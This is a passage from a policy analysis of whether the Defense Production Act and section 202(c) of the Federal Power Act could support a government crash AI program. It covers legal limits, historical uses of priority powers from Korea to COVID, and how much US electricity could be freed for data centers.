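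The threat could have led to two demands. The first was for the same Claude that other customers use, without the contract restrictions. The government could have argued that Anthropic already sold this product and therefore had to supply it. Anthropic could have answered that a supplier may refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms, if it applies those terms to everyone. It is unsettled whether a usage policy counts as a term of sale, and the Commerce Department might have overridden this exception.

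The other possible demand, that Anthropic retrain Claude to do things it had been trained to refuse, would have had a much weaker legal basis. Suppliers may turn down orders for things they do not sell. A rated order can move a customer to the front of the queue, but it is doubtful that it can force a company to design a new product. Anthropic could also have objected on free speech grounds to an order that changed what its model writes.

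Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon's threats contradicted each other, since one implied that the company was a security risk and the other that its model was essential to national security. That contradiction might have made it harder for the government to convince a judge that it needed Claude.

A crash program that ordered computing power would avoid most of these problems, because the Act gives the government a stronger claim on the machines than on the models that run on them. Accelerators are standard goods, and the program could order capacity from Amazon or Google without asking Anthropic, which rents much of its compute from them. Anthropic would then lose computing time and, as a displaced customer, have few grounds to object.

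### Critics and defenders of broad use

In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a law meant for wartime has become a general tool of presidential intervention. He says presidents of both parties have kept widening the definition of national defense to subsidize industries they favor. He could point to President Biden's use of Title III for clean energy, over the objections of some members of Congress. In October 2026 the Trump administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). The same month, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (Roll Call, 2026) reported new money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

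The National Taxpayers Union raised a similar objection to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the Act's power to collect information from companies to make developers report their largest training runs to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called it a stretch to apply wartime powers to "safe, reliable, and effective" AI when neither Congress nor the industry had agreed what those words meant. The group also doubted that AI could soon be dangerous, noting that no model had yet matched a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad. Models reached that level in 2025, which weakened this argument more than the complaint about vague standards.

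These criticisms apply less to a crash program than to a pipeline subsidy, because building military AI is much closer to the Act's original purpose. The critics' more relevant worry is that the President decides for himself what national defense requires, and a program that took a large share of the country's computing power would affect thousands of companies without a vote in Congress.

Defenders of broad use mostly want Congress to fix the Act. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, argued in a 2021 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that an updated Act could help the government both develop and govern AI. Schadlow is more concerned with the people who administer the Act. In *Rebooting Defense Production Act*, written for the conservative Hudson Institute, she found that the Pentagon's offices for the Act are often understaffed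 and lack the expertise to judge many projects, and that other agencies have the same problems. The disaster agency FEMA coordinates the Act across the government, which she thinks makes less and less sense.

Her point about staff may be the most serious one for a crash program. A department can issue one rated order with a few lawyers, but to divide accelerators among hundreds of users it would need the kind of expert staff that the Controlled Materials Plan had trouble finding. The information power would help, because officials could require every large owner to report its chips, sites and contracts before the government reallocated anything.

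### A law on short extensions

Congress has extended the Act at least 53 times. The 2018 extension expired at the end of September 2025, and most of the Act lapsed until November, for the first time since 1990-91. Congress then revived it until January 30, 2026, and the annual defense law extended it to September 30. On September 1 the House took up a stopgap spending bill (Congressional Record, 2026) that would extend it to December 11. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November, in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, that a stopgap with that end date was in force. No extension past December 11 seems to have become law by December 5.

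A lapse would not cancel contracts and loans that the government had already made. But new rated orders would need another legal basis, and the powers behind a program that depended on several years of priority deliveries could expire every few months. During the 1990-91 lapse, while the government was preparing for the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush issued an order in January 1991 that based military ratings on the Selective Service Act and the two war statutes instead. A president could do the same for a military AI program, though probably not for one with many civilian users.

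The main reform bill is H.R. 7688, *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. It would extend the Act to September 2031 and raise the limit on leftover funds from $750 million to $2 billion. It would also end the requirement that Congress approve Title III purchases above $50 million, but remove the waiver the President now uses to avoid such rules.

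Under the bill, the President could use the priority power only to address a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency that the government had formally declared. Today he needs only to consider an order necessary or appropriate. The bill would rule out a crash program that the White House presented as ordinary industrial policy, but a president could meet the new requirement by proclaiming a national emergency. Congress can end an emergency, but it would normally need two-thirds majorities to override his veto.

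A time limit might constrain a crash program more. The House Rules Committee (2026) published a June draft, apparently for the annual defense bill, under which the President could control a civilian market for no more than a year, plus up to 180 days if he reported to Congress that defense needs required it. Even with the extension, a program on Berg and Ho's three-year schedule would lose its control over the accelerator market about halfway through.

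## What priority powers have delivered since 1950

American officials have used the Defense Production Act's powers in every decade since the Korean War. Eric Chewning, a former defense official quoted in Schadlow's study for the Hudson Institute, wondered whether the Act expands capacity or amounts to "reshuffling the deck chairs." Priority and allocation orders have mostly moved existing goods from one buyer to another, often within days. Output has risen when the government also paid for new capacity, or when equipment was idle.

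### Korea: smaller civilian shares and new plants

President Truman signed the Act in September 1950 but at first hoped to mobilize without wide controls. That changed when China entered the war in late November, according to Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history written for the Army War College. Truman put nineteen agencies under a new Office of Defense Mobilization and chose Charles Wilson, who had overseen production scheduling at the War Production Board, to run it.

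The first controls were simple cuts in civilian use. In late 1950, officials ordered civilian manufacturers to use 15% less copper in January and February 1951 and 20% less in March, Time magazine reported. Carmakers expected to build 10% fewer cars that quarter because they had no practical substitute for copper in radiators.

Dorn (2024) found in *Red gold*, a study of copper, that these light controls soon proved inadequate and planners had little choice but to bring back the Controlled Materials Plan. Wilson first applied the plan only to military suppliers, but civilian firms could not compete for the remaining metal, so he extended it to them too. A crash AI program that claimed the accelerators it needed and left everyone else to bid for the rest would probably face the same pressure to ration those too.

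For the last quarter of 1951, civilian producers got 58% of the steel they had used before the war, 54% of the copper and 46% of the aluminum. A few weeks earlier, officials had promised them 65% of their prewar steel. According to Time, defense orders were not going out fast enough to replace the lost civilian work, so some factories probably lost metal before the military had anything for them to make. An AI program could repeat this mistake by taking accelerators from cloud companies before its own researchers were ready to use them.

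Military output rose quickly during the Korean War. Deliveries in the second quarter of 1952 were worth $8 billion, six times the rate of June 1950, and factories were building more than 800 military aircraft a month, three times as many as in 1950. Bell credits the mobilization plan. But military spending had also more than tripled, and annual investment in plants and equipment had grown by 35% in two years. Like Janeway's figures for 1943, the Korean figures show that output rose while controls were in force, not that the controls raised it.

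Government money probably deserves more credit than the priority powers. Federal loans and purchases under the Defense Production Act helped pay for new aluminum plants, and American aluminum production rose from 720,000 tons a year in 1950 to 1.5 million in 1954. The increase took four years, longer than the Korean War lasted.

Controls did much less to relieve other bottlenecks. By the summer of 1951 the country had a 22-month backlog of machine tool orders, partly because price ceilings had made toolmakers reluctant to expand. A 53-day steel strike in 1952 reduced output by about 20 million tons, which no allocation could replace. Planners also failed to set up a strong international system for controlling copper, and an AI program would depend on foreign governments even more.

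### Moving one order ahead of another

After the Korean War, officials mostly used priority for particular weapons. President Eisenhower gave ballistic missiles the DX rating. Elser, a company building elevators for missile silos, then fell behind on elevators for a Veterans' Affairs building. The veterans' agency sought damages but dropped its claim because the Act protects companies that obey priority orders.

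Under President Reagan, the Air Force sped up a secret project, probably the F-117 stealth aircraft, and the government made the machine-tool maker Kearney and Trecker finish two machining centers for Lockheed first. The company then missed its delivery date for Rolls-Royce, which canceled a $625,000 order. Kearney sued the government and lost because the court held that officials had frustrated its contract but had not taken its property.

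Both orders worked, but neither gave the country an extra elevator or machine tool. In 1973, after an Arab embargo cut off half of the Defense Department's oil supply, the government made American producers deliver to the military regardless of their existing contracts. This too worked without giving the country more oil. The military also reduced training and flights.

During the Vietnam War the government had spare capacity of its own. Since the 1950s it had bought machine tools and kept them in standby plants, and by 1965 it had contracts covering 12,551 tools worth about $233 million. According to a 1968 report, 9,314 of them had been put to work, and the stored equipment helped start production early. A government could also store transformers or generators for an AI program, but it would have to buy them years in advance.

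### California's gas in 2001

California's energy crisis shows how quickly a priority order can work when the goods already exist. State rules made the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) buy electricity at market prices, which reached 30 cents a kilowatt-hour, and sell it for a fraction of that. Its debts grew to $6.6 billion. PG&E's natural gas business could recover its costs, but gas suppliers feared that the whole company would go bankrupt.

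According to Fygi's testimony to Congress, *Statement of Eric J. Fygi* (2001), a company that provided about 14% of the gas for the homes and small businesses PG&E served stopped selling to the utility on January 9. Others followed, until PG&E had lost about a quarter of its regular supply for the month. On January 12 it asked President Clinton for help, and a week later the Energy Department ordered its recent suppliers to keep selling. The order covered 27 companies, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *In final act, Richardson orders gas for PG&E* (2001). The Bush administration extended it on January 23.

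Government lawyers used the Defense Production Act because the Natural Gas Policy Act seemed to let them authorize emergency gas sales but not require them. They also worried about the electricity supply. California law would have required PG&E to serve homes first by diverting gas owned by larger customers, and two-thirds of those customers' gas went to power plants. A PG&E official told CBS News that there would be "massive blackouts."

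Gas kept flowing to PG&E, which paid every supplier in full and on time. The order mainly changed who carried the risk that PG&E would not pay. It did not increase the gas supply, and it displaced few other buyers because the suppliers had sold similar amounts to PG&E in the previous month.

At a hearing in February, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *The California Energy Crisis and Use of the Defense Production Act* (2002), Senator Phil Gramm of Texas objected that the government had forced companies to sell with no guarantee of payment, and asked whether taxpayers would owe the money if PG&E defaulted. Senator Mike Enzi of Wyoming feared that putting California first would draw gas away from his state, where the temperature that morning was 30 degrees below zero. PG&E paid the companies, which left unresolved whether taxpayers would have been liable for a default.

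The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer that ran short of money. The government could order cloud companies to keep serving it for a few weeks while it found new financing. That would preserve the country's AI capacity in a panic but would not add to it.

### Ventilators, vaccines and masks

In March 2020 President Trump ordered officials to use the Act to make General Motors build ventilators. GM had already agreed to help the manufacturer Ventec, and the pandemic had shut GM's car factories. The government signed a rated contract for 30,000 ventilators at $489 million. GM used an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, and the two companies finished the order by the end of August, when hospitals needed far fewer ventilators than officials had feared. Output clearly rose, but idle factories, a willing company and a large payment probably mattered more than the president's order.

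Vaccine makers got new capacity as well as priority. The government promised to buy doses before regulators had approved them, so companies could build production lines without knowing whether their vaccines would work. Schadlow considers these commitments central to the program's success. Priority ratings helped the companies get scarce supplies such as filters and the plastic bags that line bioreactors (the tanks in which cells grow).

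Some patients lost access to a medicine as a result. Horizon Therapeutics relied on a contract manufacturer, Catalent, to fill vials of Tepezza, a drug for an eye disease that can damage sight. In December 2020 Horizon announced that government vaccine orders had taken up Catalent's capacity. Supply did not resume until the following April, and Tepezza sales fell from about $344 million in the last quarter of 2020 to about $2 million in the first quarter of 2021.

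Nobody knows how many other products had similar delays. Officials at the disaster agency FEMA told GAO that agencies can usually track their ratings but cannot see whether a company had to postpone unrated orders to meet them. The known cases of displacement come from companies that complained or went to court. A crash AI program would displace many more customers, and the government would need a way to count them to know how much the program was disrupting the rest of the economy.

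Agencies issued only one allocation order between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, and it concerned masks. In April 2020 President Trump authorized the health department and FEMA to control the distribution of scarce protective equipment, partly to stop hoarding and exports. The health department used this power to make two American companies sell it their imported shipments of masks. FEMA officials said this was the first time the country had used allocation for finished products rather than raw materials.

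Other parts of the response were slower. FEMA began work in April 2020 on a voluntary agreement among medical suppliers, but the first meeting under it was in October. FEMA and the companies agreed that this was too late to make much difference. A similar agreement among AI companies would have to go through the same steps, with the same waiting periods unless Congress shortened them, as FEMA has asked.

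The expansion money went to many things besides medicine. GAO classifies about $964 million of investments as pandemic response and public health, but roughly $730 million of this supported companies that the pandemic had hurt financially. One recipient expanded production of testing swabs, then closed a factory in late 2023 after demand collapsed.

### Energy: the 2022 finding on transformers

In June 2022 President Biden formally determined that the country needed more transformers and other grid components for its defense, which allowed the Energy Department to support their production. But the department had little money to do so. Its only investments under the Defense Production Act through fiscal year 2024 were 12 awards worth $250 million, all for electric heat pumps.

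President Trump made a similar finding on April 20, 2026, along with four others covering coal, natural gas, petroleum and large energy projects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* praises the focus on grid equipment but warns that carrying out so many findings at once would take staff and money that were not yet in place.

The findings do not require companies to do anything, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's summary, *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*. Their main purpose was to release money. A White House official told Northey and Marshall (2026, *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid*) that the Energy Department needed the findings before it could spend funds from the 2025 budget law. That law set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act, available until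 September 2027, and part of it may have gone to a Pentagon deal with the rare-earth company MP Materials.

The table compares the energy awards announced by late October 2026 with the $32 billion cost of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Roll Call described most of the awards.

| Project | Federal money, up to | Share of the Abilene site's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades at 13 coal-fired power plants | $425 million | 1.3% |
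| Oil refineries | $150 million | 0.5% |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | $75 million | 0.2% |
| Transmission in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million | 0.2% |
| Constitution gas pipeline | $42 million | 0.1% |
| Total | $742 million | 2.3% |

Even the full $1 billion would cover about three weeks of spending at Abilene if the site's cost were spread evenly over two years. Agencies invested $3.2 billion under the Act between 2018 and 2024, a tenth of the cost of Abilene.

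The transmission award is the most useful for judging what such money can buy. Appalachian Power, a utility, expects the work to take two years and add about 290 megawatts of capacity, less than a third of the power the computing equipment at Colossus 2 needs. Carrying the 18.5 gigawatts in the corrected version of Berg and Ho's estimate would take 64 projects of this size. At $50 million per project, the federal share would total $3.2 billion, a small sum for a national program. But the lines would take two years to complete even if crews could work on all 64 projects at once, and someone would still have to generate the electricity.

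None of the awards in the table goes to a transformer factory, though the April finding allows the Energy Department to support one. Congress separately gave the department $375 million for 2026 to strengthen the transformer supply chain, but that money cannot directly fund projects under the Act.

Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen called the April findings an abuse of emergency powers on behalf of "politically favored fossil fuel projects." Several of the October announcements took place in states or districts with close elections. The projects may still be useful, but a fund used partly to help campaigns is less likely to go where it would relieve a shortage.

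### An idle oil field restarted by order

The Trump administration has also used priority orders for energy. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), an executive order of March 13, let the energy secretary issue energy priority orders independently of the Commerce Department. The same day, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered Sable Offshore to restart an oil field and pipeline system off the California coast. In *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026), the Department of Energy estimated that the field could produce 50,000 barrels a day, raising the state's oil production by 15%.

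Sable was a willing producer. State regulators had kept the pipeline closed after a 2015 oil spill, and the federal order overrode them (Roosevelt Institute, *Trump Wields the Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*, 2026). By June 5, twelve weeks after the order, two cabinet-level officials had joined the company's chief executive to celebrate the restart (Gillies, *Trump Administration officials join Sable Offshore to celebrate forced restart*, 2026).

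The field is the clearest recent case in which an order under the Act raised output with little new construction, because the wells and pipes already existed. A government that wanted electricity for AI could look for similar cases, such as a finished power plant or data center that lacked only a state permit.

It is unclear whether courts would accept this. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Pipeline Order to Test Limits of Cold War-Era Authority* (2026) describes the order as a test of how far a declared energy emergency lets Washington override the states. In August a federal judge agreed to modify a court settlement so that the pipeline could keep operating (Farah, *Court allows Sable Offshore to keep carrying oil*, 2026). The decision removed one obstacle but did not necessarily settle the wider question.

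### Who would run a program now

Six departments each run a priority system for the goods they oversee. Chips and servers fall under the Commerce Department, and electricity and fuel under the Energy Department. Other agencies can place ratings through these systems. GAO counted more than 2.5 million ratings in seven years.

| Department | Ratings, fiscal years 2018 to 2024 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
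| Defense | 2.1 million | 300,000 |
| Energy | 412,204 | 59,000 |
| Homeland Security | 1,536 | 219 |
| Health and Human Services | 82 | 12 |
| Commerce | 13 | 2 |

Few of these ratings involved deciding who needed something most. The Pentagon puts a rating on every procurement contract and estimated its total number of ratings from the number of contracts it had signed. All but four of the Energy Department's ratings came from its nuclear weapons agency. Ratings given out this freely stopped setting priorities in 1941, but today they still have some effect because the military buys only a small part of what most of its suppliers make. That would not be true of a crash AI program that took most of the country's accelerators.

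The Pentagon could place a rated order for accelerators now, but getting the rating through the supply chain would be harder. The defense industry told GAO that ratings sometimes fail to reach smaller suppliers who do not know the rules. A company that makes cooling valves for data centers may never have received a rated order. In November 2024, FEMA asked Congress to raise the maximum fine for disobeying such orders from $10,000 to $100,000.

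Officials have far less experience with allocation. The main recent examples are the 2020 mask order and the Department of Energy's order to Sable, the *Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order* (2026), which gave the company's crude oil priority on one pipeline system. Neither order required officials to divide a scarce product among hundreds of competing users, as the Controlled Materials Plan did.

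Staff numbers for the offices that handle ratings are hard to find. The best public figure is for the Air Force contracting office in Dayton, Ohio, which manages the Pentagon's investments under the Act. Schadlow puts its staff at just over 60, some part-time. The health department relied on the Pentagon to make its investments until December 2023. By comparison, the War Production Board had 18,000 employees by mid-1942.

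These offices also work slowly. Getting the presidential finding for an investment usually takes 6 to 12 months, unless the President waives the requirement. In one count from fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon had committed only about 18% of the $2 billion available. Commerce Department industry surveys, the natural way to find out who owns which chips, generally take 12 to 24 months. A survey of AI compute could go faster because five companies own most of it, but officials would also need to know which customers have contracts to use it.

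Authority over energy orders has become more divided. A second White House order in September 2026 added the interior secretary, so three departments can now issue energy priority orders independently. Disputes over energy between the interior and energy secretaries go to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body. If all three departments gave priority to different projects that needed the same transformers, a transformer factory could face the problem Thordarson Electric had in 1944, when every customer had the top rating.

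Bell instead recommends a single office whose head the President appoints, like the one Truman created in 1950. He also wants to revive the executive reserve, a body of industry managers whom the Act allows the government to train for emergencies, which has been dormant for decades. Truman could fill his office with people like Wilson, who had run the wartime controls only a few years earlier. A president in 2026 would have to recruit managers from the cloud and chip companies, and they would then decide which of their former employers' customers lost computing time.

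## How much electricity could be taken from other users

The United States buys most of its advanced chips from Asia, but it generates almost all of its own electricity. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published in November, forecasts generation of 4,539 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026 and 4,595 billion in 2027. The 2026 forecast is equivalent to an average of 518 gigawatts, while peak demand is about 760 gigawatts.

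Data centers used about 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of U.S. electricity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. That is an average of 20 gigawatts, and use has grown quickly since. In July 2025 the Energy Department projected that data centers would add 50 gigawatts of demand by 2030, about half of the growth it expected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026).

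A crash AI program that needed 10 gigawatts would use only about 2% of the country's electricity. Whether it could get that much would depend on when and where it needed the power.

### Spare energy, but not at the peak

Like Seattle, the whole country has enough power plants to meet demand in its peak hour, and many of them stand idle at other times. A data center draws about the same power all year, so it uses idle plants in a mild April week but competes with air conditioners for power on a hot July evening.

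New solar farms only partly solve this. The EIA expects 72 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2026 and 2027, but demand on hot days stays high after sunset. Meanwhile, 13 gigawatts of coal plants, which can run at night, are due to retire by the end of 2027.

The Energy Department modeled what would happen if demand grew by 101 gigawatts by 2030. Hours with too little supply rose from about 8 a year to 270 in the better case and 817 in the worse one, depending mainly on how many old plants closed. The department did not expect grid operators to let this happen, and treated the shortfall as a measure of how much data center growth would be impossible without more plants and lines.

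### Room for data centers that can pause

The estimate is more favorable if data centers can cut their use during the worst hours. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), calculates how much new demand the existing grid could serve if they did. It is the source of the 76 gigawatts that Ostrovsky cites.

A Duke study covered the 22 largest US balancing authorities, the organizations that match supply and demand in each area from minute to minute. These serve 95% of the country's peak load, according to Enlit World's *Significant flexible load potential for US grid finds Duke study*. For each area, the study used the highest summer and winter demand between 2016 and 2024 as a ceiling, assuming that a system that had met that demand once could do so again. It then added a constant new load to every hour and cut that load by the excess whenever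 the total went over the ceiling. It increased the new load until these cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity that load could have used in a year.

Here is the same method for an imaginary region with a ceiling of 100 gigawatts and a new load of 10 gigawatts:

| Hours a year | Existing demand, GW | Cut to the new load, GW | Energy lost, GWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 9 | 90 |
| 30 | 96 | 6 | 180 |
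| 84 | 92 | 2 | 168 |
| 8,636 | Under 90 | 0 | 0 |

The new load loses 438 of a possible 87,600 gigawatt-hours, or 0.5%. It has to cut back in 124 hours, but in most of those hours it still runs at 80% of full power.

The Duke results for the whole country were:

| Share of annual use cut | New load the grid could serve, GW | Hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 |
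| 1% | 126 | 366 |

At each level, the average cut during the affected hours is about a quarter of the new load. Few data centers would have to shut down completely for long.

Accepting curtailment to get power sooner makes sense for a crash program. Waiting one month for a firm supply would lose a twelfth of a year's computing, while a 0.5% curtailment would lose less than two days' worth. A 100-day training run in summer could lose a larger share, because much of the curtailment would happen then. If all of the year's cuts fell within those 100 days, the run would lose about 2% of its computing time.

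### What the regional totals leave out

The Nicholas Institute, the Duke center that published the study, calls the result a first-order estimate. Its largest simplification is the assumption that electricity can move freely within each area. The area run by PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, counts as one pool, as if a plant near Chicago with spare capacity could supply a data center in Virginia at any hour. In practice, the transmission lines between them can be full.

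Local grid limits can raise the number of hours a year when a data center is short of power from a few dozen to thousands. Suppose the lines into a city can carry 5 gigawatts, and the city uses 3 gigawatts on average and 4.5 at the peak. In an average hour the lines can carry only 2 gigawatts more, so a new 2.5-gigawatt data center would be short of power for most of the year, even if the region as a whole had 15 gigawatts to spare.

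The method also assumes that a region can reach its ceiling in any week of its summer or winter season, and it ignores how long plants take to start and how fast they can change their output. Plant owners schedule repairs for the mild months, when demand is low. According to the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), PJM asked for federal emergency help on October 11, 2026, well outside the summer peak, and the order covered October 13 to 16. Plants closed for maintenance may be part of the reason PJM needed help.

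Other companies also want this capacity. If data centers add 50 gigawatts by 2030, as the Energy Department projected, they will use about two thirds of the 76 gigawatts of spare capacity. A government that started a program in 2027 would be competing with companies that had already signed contracts for the best sites.

### The emergency power in section 202(c)

The Energy Department's most direct power over the grid comes from section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress passed in 1935. It lets the energy secretary order facilities to connect to each other temporarily, and to generate, deliver or transmit electricity. The secretary can use it during a war, or after finding an emergency such as a sudden increase in demand or a shortage of power plants, lines or fuel.

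Since 2015, an order that may conflict with environmental rules can last no more than 90 days. The secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time, as often as the department considers necessary.

By one count, officials used this power 29 times before 2000, 22 of them in connection with the Second World War. The Congressional Research Service counts 39 events between 2000 and October 1, 2026, of which 23 involved hurricanes, heat waves or winter storms. Most orders were brief. In September 2023, for example, the department let 17 generating units in Texas exceed their pollution limits for four hours on each of two days.

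The Trump administration began using section 202(c) differently in May 2025. About a week before the J.H. Campbell coal plant was due to close, it ordered the plant's owner, the Michigan utility Consumers Energy, to keep it open. The utility had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on replacements. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) reports that the utility had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices. By June 2026 the Department of Energy had blocked the retirement of seven plants in six states. The grid operators do not appear to have asked for any of these orders, although PJM later supported the one for the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania.

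Estimates of the Campbell orders' cost vary widely. A lawyer for the utility put the net cost at $43 million as of May 2026, according to Canary Media, while the state of Michigan and other opponents put it much higher. Walton (2026) reported in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the utility had spent more than $300 million by November. Part of the gap between the two figures probably reflects income from selling the plant's electricity.

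The orders can also discourage new construction, because an investor has less reason to build a plant if the government may keep an old one running nearby. At the court hearing in May, Benjamin Chagnon, a lawyer for environmental groups, argued that keeping up to 1,560 megawatts on the grid indefinitely "crowds out other investment," according to Utility Dive.

On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the first Campbell order. *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) limits the emergency power to cases where inadequate supply risks substantial harm and the Energy Department in particular must act at once. The judges relied partly on the sequence of the law's provisions. They read section 202(c), the emergency power, as a last resort because it comes after section 202(a), which helps utilities plan together, and section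 202(b), which lets a state or utility ask for a federal order. They also noted that states have decided for almost a century which power plants open and close.

The department has kept issuing emergency orders despite the ruling. Within two weeks it renewed its orders for two plants in Indiana and one in Colorado. On November 13 it issued a seventh order for the Campbell plant, which runs until February 12, 2027. By then the plant will have been under emergency orders for almost 21 months, as long as the longest earlier case, in Virginia from 2017 to 2019.

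The ruling makes section 202(c) a weak tool for a crash program in peacetime. An unbuilt data center's need for power cannot easily count as an emergency, because nobody loses power if the government builds it later or somewhere else. The government would have a better case in wartime, since the law lists war as a separate ground, though the wartime order that protected Hanford's supply came from the War Production Board rather than under section 202(c). None of the uses of section 202(c) since 2000 that the Congressional Research Service describes took electricity from one group of customers to give it to another.

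### Data centers as emergency suppliers

Under some recent orders, data centers can be called on to help other customers. Large data centers have diesel or gas generators for blackouts, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators that he would order these generators to run if the grid ran short of power. In January 2026, during Winter Storm Fern, the Department of Energy authorized the main Texas grid operator to call on backup generation "at data centers and other large load customers," according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

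The Texas operator could call on backup generators only as a last resort, around the time of an Energy Emergency Alert 3, the stage at which operators may have to start cutting customers off. Seven grid operators received backup-generator orders that winter, and seven more orders followed in the summer. It is unclear how much the generators ran.

If each site in a crash program had enough generators to cover its full demand, it could leave the grid during the 100 or 200 hours of the year when the grid is most strained, without stopping work. This would require fuel deliveries and probably exemptions from local air pollution limits, which section 202(c) can override during an emergency.

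### Who decides

No single American official controls the electricity system:

| Body | Main decisions |
|---|---|
| States | Which power plants open and close, and how utilities serve homes and businesses |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Rules for wholesale electricity sales and transmission between states |
| Regional grid operators, such as PJM | Which plants run each hour, and how to plan the regional grid |
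| Utilities | Building local lines, connecting customers and, in a shortage, cutting them off |
| Energy Department | Temporary emergency orders, and proposals for FERC to consider |

Most of Texas has its own grid and operator, ERCOT, which is largely outside FERC's authority.

Federal rules for connecting data centers are still changing. In October 2025 Wright used a rarely used power to propose that FERC write rules for connecting very large users to the transmission system. FERC was already considering how to treat data centers next to power plants. In December it directed PJM to write rules for these sites, recognizing that they can limit how much power they draw from the grid (FERC, *Order Regarding Intent to Act*, 2026).

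The December order would also keep a crash program from quickly taking the whole output of an existing nuclear plant by building beside it. The plant cannot withdraw its capacity from the grid until the upgrades needed to keep the grid reliable are in service, and its owner must pay for them, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

In June 2026 FERC ordered the regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large users. Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) explains that FERC did not impose one national set of rules. This approach may lead to fewer lawsuits, but a program with sites in four regions would have to follow four sets of rules.

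PJM, the country's largest grid operator, had a plan similar to the Duke proposal that would have connected large data centers sooner if they accepted power cuts until they had matching new power plants. On October 9 FERC rejected most of it, partly because the plan for cutting off these customers intruded on the states' authority, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* by Howland (2026). PJM therefore still lacks settled rules for the kind of flexible service that makes the 76 gigawatts available.

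*Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM proposed in November to study new large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators proposed rules on flexible demand or asked large users to bring their own generating capacity. A one-year review would be an improvement for many developers, but it is a third of the time Berg and Ho gave their whole project. The priority ratings in the Defense Production Act would do little to shorten the review, because the delay comes from engineering studies and regulatory approval.

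### Ten gigawatts for four sites

Suppose a president wants 10 gigawatts for a crash AI program within a year, divided equally among four sites. Each site would need 2.5 gigawatts, more than twice what the computing equipment at Colossus 2 needs. By the corrected version of Berg and Ho's estimate, the four sites together could run about 15 million H100 equivalents.

Running constantly, the program would use 87.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The table compares this with the EIA's forecast of what each group of customers would buy in 2026, as reported in Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). The last row is what remains of the national total.

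| Customers | Expected use in 2026, billion kWh | Cut needed to free 10 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 1,541 | 5.7% |
| Shops, offices, data centers and other commercial users | 1,520 | 5.8% |
| Industry and everything else | About 1,200 | 7% |

Spreading a 6% cut across the country would free a little power in thousands of places but very little near the four sites. The government would need to find large users close to the sites whose supply it could cut.

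Cryptocurrency mines would be the easiest users to take electricity from, because they already have grid connections and few voters would object. The US government estimated in early 2024 that they used 0.6% to 2.3% of American electricity, an average of 3 to 11 gigawatts. Most mines are much smaller than 2.5 gigawatts, however, so closing them would help mainly where several share the same part of the grid.

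Using other data centers makes more sense than taking their power, since they already have buildings, cooling and power lines. The government could also replace their older chips. The average chip in the world's stock needs only about half as much power as an H100 for the same computing. Replacing H100s with newer chips could at least double a site's computing without a larger grid connection, if the building could cool them. It would still displace whoever was using the old machines.

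**Industry.** Closing a factory can free a large block of power in one place. A smelter that makes 250,000 tons of aluminum a year needs about 400 megawatts around the clock. But freeing 10 gigawatts would take 25 such smelters, and the United States has only a handful left. Closing them would also hurt weapons makers that need the metal. The program would have to take power from steel mills, chemical plants and refineries as well, and the workers and members of Congress tied to each plant might object.

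**Households.** According to the IFP, 10 gigawatts would supply 7.5 million homes. No government is likely to disconnect that many homes for a year, and it would not have to. Households and the AI program would compete for electricity mainly during shortages lasting a few hours.

### What the lines allow

Even if enough users gave up their electricity, the power lines might not be able to deliver it to the data centers. The mainland United States has three main grids, in the East, the West and Texas, with only small links between them, so closing a smelter in Washington State would provide almost no extra power to a data center in Texas.

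Each site also needs enough power lines to keep running if one fails. If a high-voltage line can safely carry 900 megawatts, three lines can supply a 2,500-megawatt site, but the operator needs a fourth as a spare. The substations at the other end must also have room. A site that replaces a large factory or a retired power plant may already have some of these lines. On open land, the program would have to build them, which takes years.

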